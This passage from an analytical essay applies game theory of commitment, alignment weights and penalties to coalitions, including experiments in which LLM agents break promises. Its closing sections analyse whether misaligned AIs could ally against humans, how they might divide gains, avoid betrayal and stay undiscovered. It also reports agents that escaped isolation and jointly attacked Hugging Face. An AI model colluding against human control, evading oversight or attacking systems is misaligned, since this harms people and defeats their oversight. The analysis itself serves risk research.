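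For the invented coalitions, a report might read: "We studied 100 failed two-member coalitions that offered a joint gain. A penalty larger than any temptation would have prevented 60 failures if the members' aims had stayed the same. A fully shared aim, known to both members, would have prevented all 100 without any penalty. Either change alone would have prevented the same 60, and no failure required both." A reader can calculate the Shapley shares from these counts, but cannot tell from "30 per cent commitment, 70 per cent interests" alone how many failures the penalty would have prevented.

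Pearce and Greenland (2023) similarly say in *On causal and preventive interdependence* that, for disease, it is essential to present the separate and joint effects. In their example, 35 of every 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking get lung cancer. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of these cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25, but 21 cases are counted in both figures.

The rule also helps with unclear cases such as Italy and Austria-Hungary. A coder who takes the telegrams at face value would record that neither a binding promise nor a larger offer alone would have prevented the failure, but that both together might have. The coder should add that "a larger offer" means more land, not a shared aim, and that even both changes might not have been enough if Vienna could never have matched the Entente's terms.

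## Testing interests and enforcement separately in experiments

Experimenters can run the same deal many times and change one condition at a time, such as whether the agreement is binding or whether the parties care about each other. Historians cannot do this with the talks between Rome and Vienna. The study of students in Nanjing made the rising player's plan binding in one version and changed the odds of winning in another. But in every version students earned only their own tokens, so the study did not test what happens when players have a stake in each other's earnings.

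Separating the two causes takes a crossed design with four groups. One group plays with neither enforcement nor aligned interests, one with enforcement only, one with aligned interests only, and one with both. Without the group that has both, researchers could learn what each change does alone, but not whether the effect of a penalty depends on how much the players care about each other.

The condition from the small example, *F* + 5*w* ≥ 2, predicts that it does. The left-hand side adds the penalty to the weighted harm, but the deal either holds or fails. The table shows the share of deals that should hold in each group.

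| Size of the changes | Neither | Penalty only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 2, *w* = 0.4; every temptation is 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *F* = 1, *w* = 0.2; every temptation is 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *F* = 1, *w* = 0.2; temptations spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the separate effects of the two changes do not add up to their combined effect, which statisticians call an interaction. The same was true of the large and small improvements in the previous section.

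In the third row the effects do add up, because each extra unit on the left-hand side saves the same number of deals. An experimenter seeing this pattern might conclude that interests and enforcement work independently, when it arose only because the players faced a range of temptations. The design therefore has to hold the temptation constant, or at least record it for every pair.

It would also be worth adding a group with a fully shared aim and no penalty, to test the claim that every commitment problem involves an actual or feared divergence of interests. The claim would be wrong if the group's members knew each other's aims, agreed on the best plan and still broke it at each other's expense.

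### A game of chips and promises

Some of the best recent evidence on enforcement among AI agents comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). It introduces CT-Bench, a two-player game for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a tile uses up one chip of that tile's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips, one of which is needed to enter the green goal tile. Reaching the goal earns a player 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who falls short scores nothing.

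In the main version, players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and either can refuse when the time comes. The 80 boards come in three types:

- On 20 independent boards, both players can finish with their own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

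Suppose that on a mutually dependent board Blue has already paid for the two tiles Red could not afford. Assuming both take a shortest route, Red will finish with 70 points if it pays for Blue's two tiles in return, and with 80 if it refuses. Blue will get 70 if Red pays and nothing if Red refuses. Refusing would gain Red 10 points and deprive Blue of 70, so Red should keep its promise if *F* + 70*w* ≥ 10, where *F* is the penalty for breaking the promise and *w* is the alignment weight, or how much Red values Blue's points relative to its own. Without a penalty, a weight of one seventh would be enough. Wyse and colleagues tried to hold the weight at zero by telling every model that it was a selfish agent that cared only about its own score.

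In three further conditions, the players first had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract:

- A programmatic trading contract lists the tiles that each player will pay for. Code makes the payments automatically, and a player who has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- A natural-language trading contract keeps the agreement as a conversation. A separate model acts as judge, reading the conversation before each move and deciding whether the agreement covers it.
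- A programmatic points contract commits a player who reaches the goal to give the other an agreed number of points, up to 20.

Six models each played against copies of themselves. Wyse and colleagues calculate that the models broke 32 per cent of their promises on average without contracts, although the plain average of the six rates below is 37 per cent. The last two columns cover all 80 boards.

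| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, programmatic trading contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

The contract made little difference to the two models that kept their promises most often, and the model that broke its promises most often gained the most from it. This is roughly what the condition predicts, except that Scout broke half its promises and gained nothing from a contract, while GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises and gained a lot.

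On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract and 79 per cent with a programmatic trading contract. Some of this gain could have come from planning a route together, since only players with contracts had a negotiation stage. In a second version of the game, players swap chips on the spot, so nobody relies on a promise of later help. Across all boards, the programmatic trading contract raised the share of games in which both finished from 65 to 71 per cent when players could swap at once, and from 60 to 79 per cent when help came later. If planning were the whole explanation, the two gains should have been about equal. Wyse and colleagues do not test the difference between them, but it suggests that enforcement mattered.

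With natural-language contracts, both players finished only 46 per cent of the mutually dependent boards, fewer than with no contract. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, but accurate enforcement could not make up for what the contracts left out. Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, but the players needed help with four. Players with programmatic contracts often arranged the rest through further promises. Those with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many, and when they declined to trade, they usually cited the contract they already had.

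On the asymmetric boards, a few of Red's chips, worth 5 points each, could raise Blue's score from zero to about 70, so the players had a large gain to share. Programmatic trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and left Red's essentially unchanged. Red could have asked for more in return for its help, but in about half of these contracts the two players agreed to cover the same number of tiles. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed better bargains. The instruction to be selfish may also not have fully worked, since both Llama models often made trades that brought them no benefit.

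### When a different partner makes the contract worth more

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. The totals below are the sum of the two players' average scores, out of a possible 140.

| First player and second player | No contract | Programmatic trading contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130.0 | 120.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 133.5 | 119.8 |
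| GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 30B | 8.0 | 101.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 113.7 |

Haiku kept all 81 promises it made to GPT-4.1 in the games without contracts, and adding a contract slightly lowered the pair's combined score. The smaller Qwen model kept only 6 of its 133 promises, and adding a contract raised the combined score by 59 or 93 points, depending on who went first. An interaction would produce this pattern, with enforcement helping a lot with one partner and not at all with another.

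But swapping one model for another changes more than alignment. The smaller Qwen model also turned down trades that would have helped it, which looks more like poor planning than selfishness. Haiku may have kept its word because of an alignment weight, meaning that it gave some weight to GPT-4.1's score. It may also have done so because it tends to keep promises whoever benefits, or to avoid losing help later.

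### A contract that also changes interests

The points contract is harder to classify. Suppose Blue promises Red 10 points if Blue reaches the goal. Red then gets 80 whether it helps or refuses, so it no longer gains by refusing. One analyst could record the promise as a penalty of 10, because Red loses that much by refusing. Another could record it as an alignment weight of one seventh, because Red now receives 10 of Blue's 70 points and so has a stake in Blue's success. The two analysts would be describing the same line of code, and they could not tell from Red's choice which of them was right.

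These contracts had little effect in the main version of the game, where the share of games in which both players finished rose from 60 to 62 per cent. They did somewhat better where temptation was strongest. On some boards, one player controls the last tiles before the goal and can reach a point where it no longer needs its partner but its partner still needs it, much like Sam once the roof is on. That player broke 30 per cent of its promises at those tiles without a contract and 21 per cent with a points contract.

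*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) has the same difficulty. It compares four ways to sustain cooperation between LLM agents: repeated play, reputation, a mediator that acts for the players, and contracts. Mediation and contracts worked best. But the contracts are payments that depend on the outcome, so they also change what each player stands to gain from the other's choices. Isolating enforcement requires a contract that penalises a breach without giving a player a share of its partner's success.

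CT-Bench has other limits. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones might negotiate better contracts or find more profitable ways to break promises. Most importantly, every player had the same selfish instructions. The boards vary how much the players need each other and what they can get alone, but not how much they care about each other's scores.

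Changing the scoring would turn the game into a crossed design. Each player could receive its own points plus *w* times its partner's, with the same boards and chance to talk beforehand. In the example above, neither a penalty of 5 nor a weight of one fourteenth should be enough alone to make Red keep its promise, but the two together should be just enough.

### Setting and measuring how much an agent cares

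Psychologists have a measure close to the alignment weight, called social value orientation. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes it as an angle on a graph, with a player's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the other players on the vertical axis. If a player values the two in the proportions given by the angle, its *w* is the tangent of the angle. The "prosocial" range starts at 22.45 degrees, or a weight of about 0.41, which happens to be almost exactly what the small coalition needs to survive without a penalty.

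The study gave LLM players different orientations in Port of Mars, a game in which they divide their resources between personal gain and maintaining a shared system. It warns that the models may have prosocial habits that a prompt cannot fully override. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the same measure in the centipede game, where players take turns and each can end the game to secure the larger share. In an earlier centipede game experiment with people, those who gave more weight to others' welfare cooperated more.

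An experimenter who uses a prompt to set the weight a player puts on a partner's payoff should therefore check it afterwards. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated this weight from players' choices and found an average of 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents running the model Llama 3.3 70B. If those averages carried over to the small coalition, it would need a penalty of 0.3 with a typical person as the second partner and 0.95 with a typical agent. But the agents' instructions varied their taste for risk, and the weight changed too, averaging 0.31 when two risk-loving characters played each other and zero when a risk-loving character met a neutral one.

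Building the weight into an agent's training is more reliable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trains agents by trial and error, with explicit weights on their own rewards and on those of others. The experimenter then knows what the agents were trained to pursue, although they may learn it imperfectly.

Choosing models with a good record of honesty would not be a safe substitute. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models announce their actions before acting in six repeated games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In one-shot games, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that models broke public promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. When they had only two actions to choose from, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities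 to profit from breaking a promise. A model's record in one game may therefore reflect the temptations in that game more than how much the model cares for its partners.

### How close recent studies come to a crossed design

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) varied both what agents were told to do and what they stood to lose. The agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks of deliveries and payments, with no mechanism to execute it for them. They broke the contract and exploited a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 per cent of games. When prompts told them not to, or described institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

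Both remedies worked, which fits the first row of the table at the start of this section. But an agent could obey an instruction to comply without caring whether its partner gains. The incentives also reached the agents through a prompt, so some agents may have treated them as a hint about how to behave. Testing whether either treatment added anything to the other would require a group that received both.

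*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) introduces institutions in sequence, starting with agents alone and then adding speech, more varied partners, enforcement, wages and so on. It therefore measures the gain from enforcement only where speech and varied partners are already present. A different order might give a different figure, as it did for the shares of failed coalitions. Before any institutions were added, cooperation also ranged from zero for a Qwen model to 100 per cent for Claude, so a penalty that raised cooperation among the Qwen agents could not have raised it among the Claude agents.

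*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines how agents' broad objectives shape the strategies they write when they can read each other's programs before playing. Testing the same objectives with the programs hidden as well as visible would bring the study close to a crossed design.

A complete experiment should also include cases where enforcement cannot produce a deal. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes close to this with nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Personal agents assign four employees to two tasks. Alice and Carol have each said privately that they will not work with Bob, but one of them must. Most runs ended without a valid assignment, usually because neither agent gave way. A penalty for breaking agreements would rarely have applied, because the agents seldom reached one. Letting Alice's agent offer Carol a binding favour in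 return for working with Bob might have helped, though neither employee had authorised such a trade.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers should treat agents' individual objectives and the rules that govern them as separate, tunable variables. They find that existing systems have only some of the properties they consider necessary. There still seems to be no experiment on coalitions of AI agents that varies both alignment of interests and enforcement and includes all four combinations.

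### What a count of participants leaves out

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even harder to divide between the two causes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact through a shared message board, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

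The 700 were the great majority of the agents using the board at the time, so many of the other 500 may not have been there to join any coalition. An agent that was there and stayed out might have wanted something different, or it might have wanted the same thing but doubted that the others would do their part, and the count would be the same either way.

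## Judging what AI commitment mechanisms would change

Agents that stay out of a coalition because they don't trust the others might join if promises were more credible. People who write about advanced AI have proposed several ways to make promises more credible, and the small coalition from earlier sections helps to compare these proposals. Each partner gets 3 alone and 5 if they cooperate, but if the second betrays the first, the first gets 0 and the second gets 7. The second keeps its word if *F* + 5*w* ≥ 2, and the first joins if it puts the chance of betrayal, *q*, at 0.4 or less.

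| Mechanism | What it changes |
|---|---|
| An outside body punishes breaches | Raises *F* |
| Partners read each other's programs before they act | Has the same effect as raising *F* |
| Partners reveal their aims | Lowers *q* if the aims are shared |
| Partners hand power to a successor with mixed goals | Raises *w* for the successor |

### A penalty from outside

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how advanced AIs might bind themselves, considers a central system that several AIs build together. The system could raise *F* by punishing AIs that break agreements. Since *F* is an expected penalty, a fine of 4 with a 50% chance of detection gives *F* = 2, which would be just enough to hold the small coalition together even if the partners did not care about each other at all.

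The enforcer has to be able to notice a breach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that anyone watching the game can see being broken, such as disarmament, where a player promises never to take certain actions. Detection raises *F* only if somebody then punishes the offender.

The central system could instead check whether an AI means what it promises, but according to the post, this would probably take a lot of resources. The checker might need far more computing power than the AIs it examines, and even a large advantage may not be enough. Humans, for example, still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The resources for the checker would have to come out of what the AIs gain by cooperating. In the small coalition that gain is 4 in total, so a checker that uses more than that is not worth building.

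Reputation can supply a penalty more easily, but according to the post, it would probably stop working when stakes keep rising. An AI could keep its small promises for years and then break the most important one. If winning at that point would let it eliminate its rivals, it would not need to worry about losing future deals with them.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player who will play only once does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two such players get 1 each.

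In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs that read each other's code before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though they are selfish and will never meet again.

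Defecting against a cooperator would still bring an extra 2 points. But a program written to take those points gets 1 instead of 5, as if it had been penalized 4 points. The same happens in the small coalition if the first partner reads the second's program and stays out when that program would betray. The second partner then gets 3 instead of 7 from a program that betrays, again as if penalized 4 points. The partners' concern for each other stays at zero in both cases.

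Checking for identical code is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Their code guarantees that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the proof of mutual cooperation exists. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof, so it defects and avoids being exploited.

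Adam Kalai and colleagues published a more general theorem in 2010. It covers agents that know each other's payoffs, can make their commitments depend on each other's, and can randomise jointly. As Clifton summarises it, such agents can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Many outcomes meet this condition, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose among eight programs and can read each other's code fully. It lists 21 basic equilibria. Both players always cooperate in 16 of them, cooperate together with probability 11/18 in one, and never cooperate together in the other four.

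### How well language models do this

These theorems concern idealised programs, and early attempts to use the idea in practice went badly. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. The paper proposes a game in which players write their strategies in prose and an LLM interprets them, which avoids the need for formal analysis.

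LLMs are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without the programs' comments and class names, and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made some choices at random.

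The small coalition could survive some misreading. Suppose the first partner joins whenever it judges the second's program to be honest, and that it recognises honest programs with probability *a* but mistakes treacherous ones for honest with probability *b*. An honest program then earns 3 + 2*a* on average, and a treacherous one earns 3 + 4*b*. An honest program therefore does at least as well as a treacherous one if treacherous programs are accepted no more than half as often as honest ones. A reader that is right 88 per cent of the time about both kinds would easily be accurate enough, since an honest program would earn 4.76 and a treacherous one 3.48. But the 239 programs came from an existing library, and a program written to deceive the reader might fool it more often.

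Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches the agents could study their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

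This is encouraging, but code-reading may not have caused the cooperation. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, many agents settled on simple strategies that reciprocated both cooperation and defection. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the threat of retaliation could have sustained cooperation even between programs that never read each other's code. A test of Tennenholtz's idea would need selfish agents and a single round, so that no agent could retaliate.

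The experiments by Lin and colleagues do not test it either. They had o4-mini write programs in response to a partner's code, and in three simple games it quickly found the best joint result. But both players always received the same payoff, so neither could gain by betraying the other. In a more complicated game about collecting food together, results varied widely and worsened in the later stages.

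Both studies also concern short programs that LLMs write, rather than the LLMs themselves. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that another network cannot usefully read as a strategy. An AI can therefore bind itself through readable code only if that code makes the decision and the AI cannot replace or bypass it.

### Revealing aims

Disclosure affects the first partner's fear, not the second's temptation. If the second partner could prove that it shared the first's aims, it would reduce *q* to zero and allow a coalition that mistaken fear would have prevented.

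AIs might be able to prove their trustworthiness in ways that people cannot. One commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* imagines two AIs that run copies of each other in invented situations where betrayal would benefit the copies. The test would fail if a copy behaved well because it recognised the test.

Revealing too much can also be dangerous, for example by exposing a military weakness. Clifton suggests that each AI could make a copy of itself, which would inspect the other's copy and send back only what the two AIs need to reach a deal. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose running AIs inside secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which program is running and deletes what the AIs have learned if the talks fail. This would help with a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified: a buyer wants to inspect information before paying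 for it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Their proposal also relies on a commitment, because the parties have to trust that the information will be deleted.

Disclosure doesn't help a partner who would betray. If the second partner has a weight of zero and faces no penalty, honest disclosure makes the first stay out, and both get 3. The second could do better by changing its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might do this to cooperate or bargain better. If the second partner raised its weight to 0.4 and could prove it, the first would join, and the second would get 5, a gain of 2 even by its old, selfish standard.

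### Merging goals

Value merging extends this to both partners. They build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and give it control of their resources. This is the merger Dai had in mind, and Clifton lists it among the ways AIs might credibly commit to a treaty.

If the successor gives each partner's goal half the weight, it values working together at (5 + 5)/2 = 5 and betraying the first partner's goal for the second's at (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so it has no reason to betray. More generally, if the second goal has a weight of λ and the first has 1 − λ, the successor has no reason to betray as long as 5 is at least 7λ, which means that λ can be as high as five sevenths. At that limit, the first goal counts two fifths as much as the second, which is the same alignment weight of 0.4 that kept the coalition together without a penalty.

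Value merging therefore works by removing the conflict of interest, although its supporters usually present it as a commitment device. Ruth's accountant could say that the partners had finally found a binding contract, and the neighbour could describe the same act by saying that they had stopped wanting different things.

Merging would not save every coalition that a shared aim would save, because the founders decide whether to merge while they still have their original goals. In each of the 40 invented deadlocks considered earlier, at least one member would have refused, so merging would have prevented only the same 60 failures as full enforcement. If the members of 25 of the deadlocked coalitions would have accepted a coin toss, a successor that honoured the result could have saved those too.

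A successor that honours a coin toss may have to be irrational by the usual definition. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, argued that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. The two flats worth 45 and 25 show how this could happen. Each founder would accept an even chance of the larger flat, but not the smaller one for certain. A successor that weighted the founders equally would value either assignment at 70, so it would have no reason to toss the coin. The founders want a successor that prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which standard decision theory rules out.

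### What the founders still have to settle

Two AIs that merge must still agree on how much weight their successor gives each of their goals. Suppose the successor will have 10 units of resources and will divide them between the two goals in proportion to their weights. Each founder can get 3 units alone, so both would accept any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and each would prefer 0.7 for itself. They also need a common scale for their goals. Multiplying all of an AI's values by ten changes none of its own choices, but would make its goal count ten times as much in the successor's decisions. Because the terms of a merger could last indefinitely, Fearon's model of long-lasting agreements suggests that the founders may hold out for a long time.

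The handover can recreate the commitment problem. Suppose each AI has resources worth 3, and the pooled resources are worth only 8, which the successor will divide equally between the two AIs' goals. If the first AI hands over its resources and the second then keeps its own, the successor still spends half of what it has on the second AI's goal. That goal ends up with 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 if both had handed over. The first AI's goal gets only 1.5, compared with 3 if it had acted alone. The founders can prevent this by designing the successor to spend nothing on the second AI's goal until that AI's resources arrive. Backing out then leaves the second AI with 3 instead of 4, though an AI could still secretly hold back some of its resources.

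Both founders also have to check that the successor will pursue the agreed goals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers such checks plausible for AIs whose goals take a compact, explicit form, but less so for systems as opaque as today's neural networks. Even an AI that redesigned itself to be easy to read could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand. The more capable founder might also hide a flaw that the other could not find. A commenter on the post thought that examining a large neural network might be easier than hiding intentions in one.

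These checks take time, and Clifton warns that AIs might not have it. An AI may decide not to design a more transparent successor if doing so would make it fall behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build a successor.

### Promises that clash

If the AIs commit before they talk, credible promises can make the outcome worse. Suppose each founder must fix the smallest weight it will accept, either 0.4 or 0.6, without knowing the other's choice, and they share anything left over equally. If both choose 0.4, each gets 5. If only one chooses 0.4, it gets 4 and the other gets 6. If both choose 0.6, their demands add up to more than 1, so they don't merge and each gets 3.

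A founder who thinks the other will be modest with probability *p* expects 3 + 3*p* from the high demand and 4 + *p* from the modest one, so the high demand is better when *p* is more than one half. If each founder thinks the other will probably be modest, both make the high demand and the merger fails. Neither has broken a promise, so stronger enforcement would only stop them from backing down.

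*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) finds that even when the players' programs can respond to each other, they can fail to reach a deal if each player is confident enough that the other's program will give way. Clifton suggests adding a second commitment to try another way of bargaining if the first demands clash. This can lead to a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that makes every player better off with certainty.

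Sauerberg and Oesterheld caution that proofs of such improvements usually depend on assumptions about how people play different games. The founders' example shows why those assumptions matter. If the founders agree in advance that a clash will give each of them 4 instead of 3, they are better off if they would have clashed anyway. But the high demand now brings 4 + 2*p*, which is more than the modest demand's 4 + *p* for any *p* above zero. Founders who would both have been modest and received 5 each might now both make the high demand and receive 4.

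### A successor that changes its mind

A successor could also fail to keep to its own plans if its founders differed in how much they cared about the future. Suppose each year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by half for one founder and by a tenth for the other, so their yearly discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. The successor weights the founders equally and must choose between a benefit of 10 to both in year one and a benefit of 14 to both in year two.

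In year zero, the successor values the 10 at 10 × (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 7 and the 14 at 14 × (0.5² + 0.9²)/2 = 7.42, so it plans to wait. A year later, the 10 is available immediately and is worth the full 10, while the 14 is still a year away and is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so the successor takes the 10. Neither founder's patience has changed, and neither would have switched if deciding alone.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time, unless it follows one person alone or sometimes overrides a preference that everyone shares. Creating a successor therefore removes the conflict between its founders, but the successor comes to disagree with its own earlier plans, as Ruth did when she planned a tedious job on Sunday and skipped it on Monday.

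Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the proof assumes the group judges the future the same way every year. A group can be consistent if, when it is founded, it fixes a different set of weights for each calendar date. To get each year's weights, it must multiply each member's weight from the previous year by that member's discount factor, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the equal weights of year zero become about 0.36 for the impatient founder and 0.64 for the patient one in year one.

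| Option | Valued in year zero | Valued in year one with equal weights | Valued in year one with weights fixed by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in year one | 7.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 in year two | 7.42 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

With the dated weights, the successor still prefers the 14 in year one and keeps to its plan. Millner and Heal also question the experimental support for Jackson and Yariv's view. When people chose for a group in the experiments, three quarters favoured the present and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. But they made each choice only once, so the experiments could not show whether anyone would have abandoned a plan later.

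The reply requires the successor to remember when its founders created it and to give the impatient founder's goal less weight every year. By year ten, the patient founder's goal has 99.7 per cent of the weight. The impatient founder might accept this at the start because it cares mostly about the early years. But if it still had any power in year ten, it would have good reason to demand equal weights again. The successor would have to refuse, and any system it built to replace itself would have to continue the same schedule.

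Millner and Heal defend such a refusal with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would take some of Bertha's money to make the twins equal again, which Millner and Heal think most people would find unfair. They consider fixed weights less realistic when a group's membership changes, such as when each generation decides how much of a country's oil to extract. A coalition that kept admitting new AIs could face the same difficulty, because the newcomers would have had no say in the original schedule.

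## Asking whether an AI coalition would hold

The number of coalitions that any of these mechanisms would save depends on how much the members already care about each other's goals. A figure from human history therefore cannot simply be applied to AIs, even if a historian has defined it precisely.

In the small coalition, the second partner keeps its word if *F* + 5*w* ≥ 2, where *F* is the penalty and *w* is the alignment weight. Suppose human coalitions start with no penalty and have weights spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. Practically all of them fail. A penalty of 1 would save the half with weights of at least 0.2. Now suppose the weights among AIs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, because their goals have less in common. The same penalty would save practically none of their coalitions, while a penalty of 2 would save every coalition in both groups.

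| Share of coalitions that hold | *F* = 0 | *F* = 1 | *F* = 1.5 | *F* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, *w* from 0 to 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| AIs with distant goals, *w* from 0 to 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| AIs with related goals, *w* from 0.2 to 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row covers the case where AIs have more in common than human allies do, perhaps because they are copies of one model. Half of their coalitions would then hold without any penalty.

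Higher stakes also make betrayal more tempting. If a successful betrayal were worth 9 instead of 7, the temptation would be 4, and a penalty of 2 would save practically none of the human coalitions. A coalition that could take control of the world's resources might well offer larger temptations than the alliances in a historian's sample.

The human figure would apply to AIs only if they had similar weights, temptations and outside options, and if their mechanism imposed a similar penalty. Someone who knew all that could work out whether the AIs' coalition would hold without using the human figure.

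### Five questions to ask instead

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An AI coalition against humans would be a case of collusion, and to succeed it would have to avoid miscoordination and conflict among its own members. Whether it could do so depends on five questions:

1. How far do the AIs' goals diverge over what happens after they succeed?
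2. What does each AI gain by joining, compared with its outside option?
3. What temptation arises at each stage, and which mechanism deals with it?
4. Can the AIs settle how to divide the gains in time?
5. What can each AI verify about the others?

The order matters because an AI with nothing to gain from success has no reason to join, however binding the others' promises are.

**Goals after success.** Two AIs can agree that humans should lose control and disagree about everything else. Suppose an AI values its own control of the world at 10 and human control at 0. If it also values a rival's control at 0, an even chance of either AI taking over is worth 5 to it, so it prefers that chance to leaving humans in charge. If it dislikes the rival's plans enough to value the rival's control at −4, the chance is worth 3. At −10, the chance is worth 0, the same as human control. AIs whose goals are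 very different but not opposed may therefore gain a lot by working together.

**Outside options.** An AI that stays out of the coalition might keep working for humans, accept a reward for reporting the others, or join a rival coalition.

Before the attempt, a member could report the others. During it, a member could hold back and let the others take the risks. Afterwards, the strongest member could keep more than its share. Suppose these temptations are worth 2, 1 and 6, the penalty for giving in is 2 at every stage, and no member cares about the others' goals. The coalition would survive the first two stages and collapse at the last. Members who foresee this may refuse to start.

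Some commitment mechanisms are also unavailable when the coalition first needs them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* concedes that AIs could not hand their resources to a shared successor while humans were still around. They would have to rely on a promise to merge later, and the post adds that each AI might then try to sabotage the successor to benefit itself.

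The AIs would have to agree on how to divide the gains before they were discovered. As in Fearon's model, a long future gives each AI a reason to hold out for a bigger share, but a secret coalition cannot bargain indefinitely. If it has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of remaining secret for ten months. The AIs could postpone the division until they have won, but this would increase the temptation to defect at the final stage.

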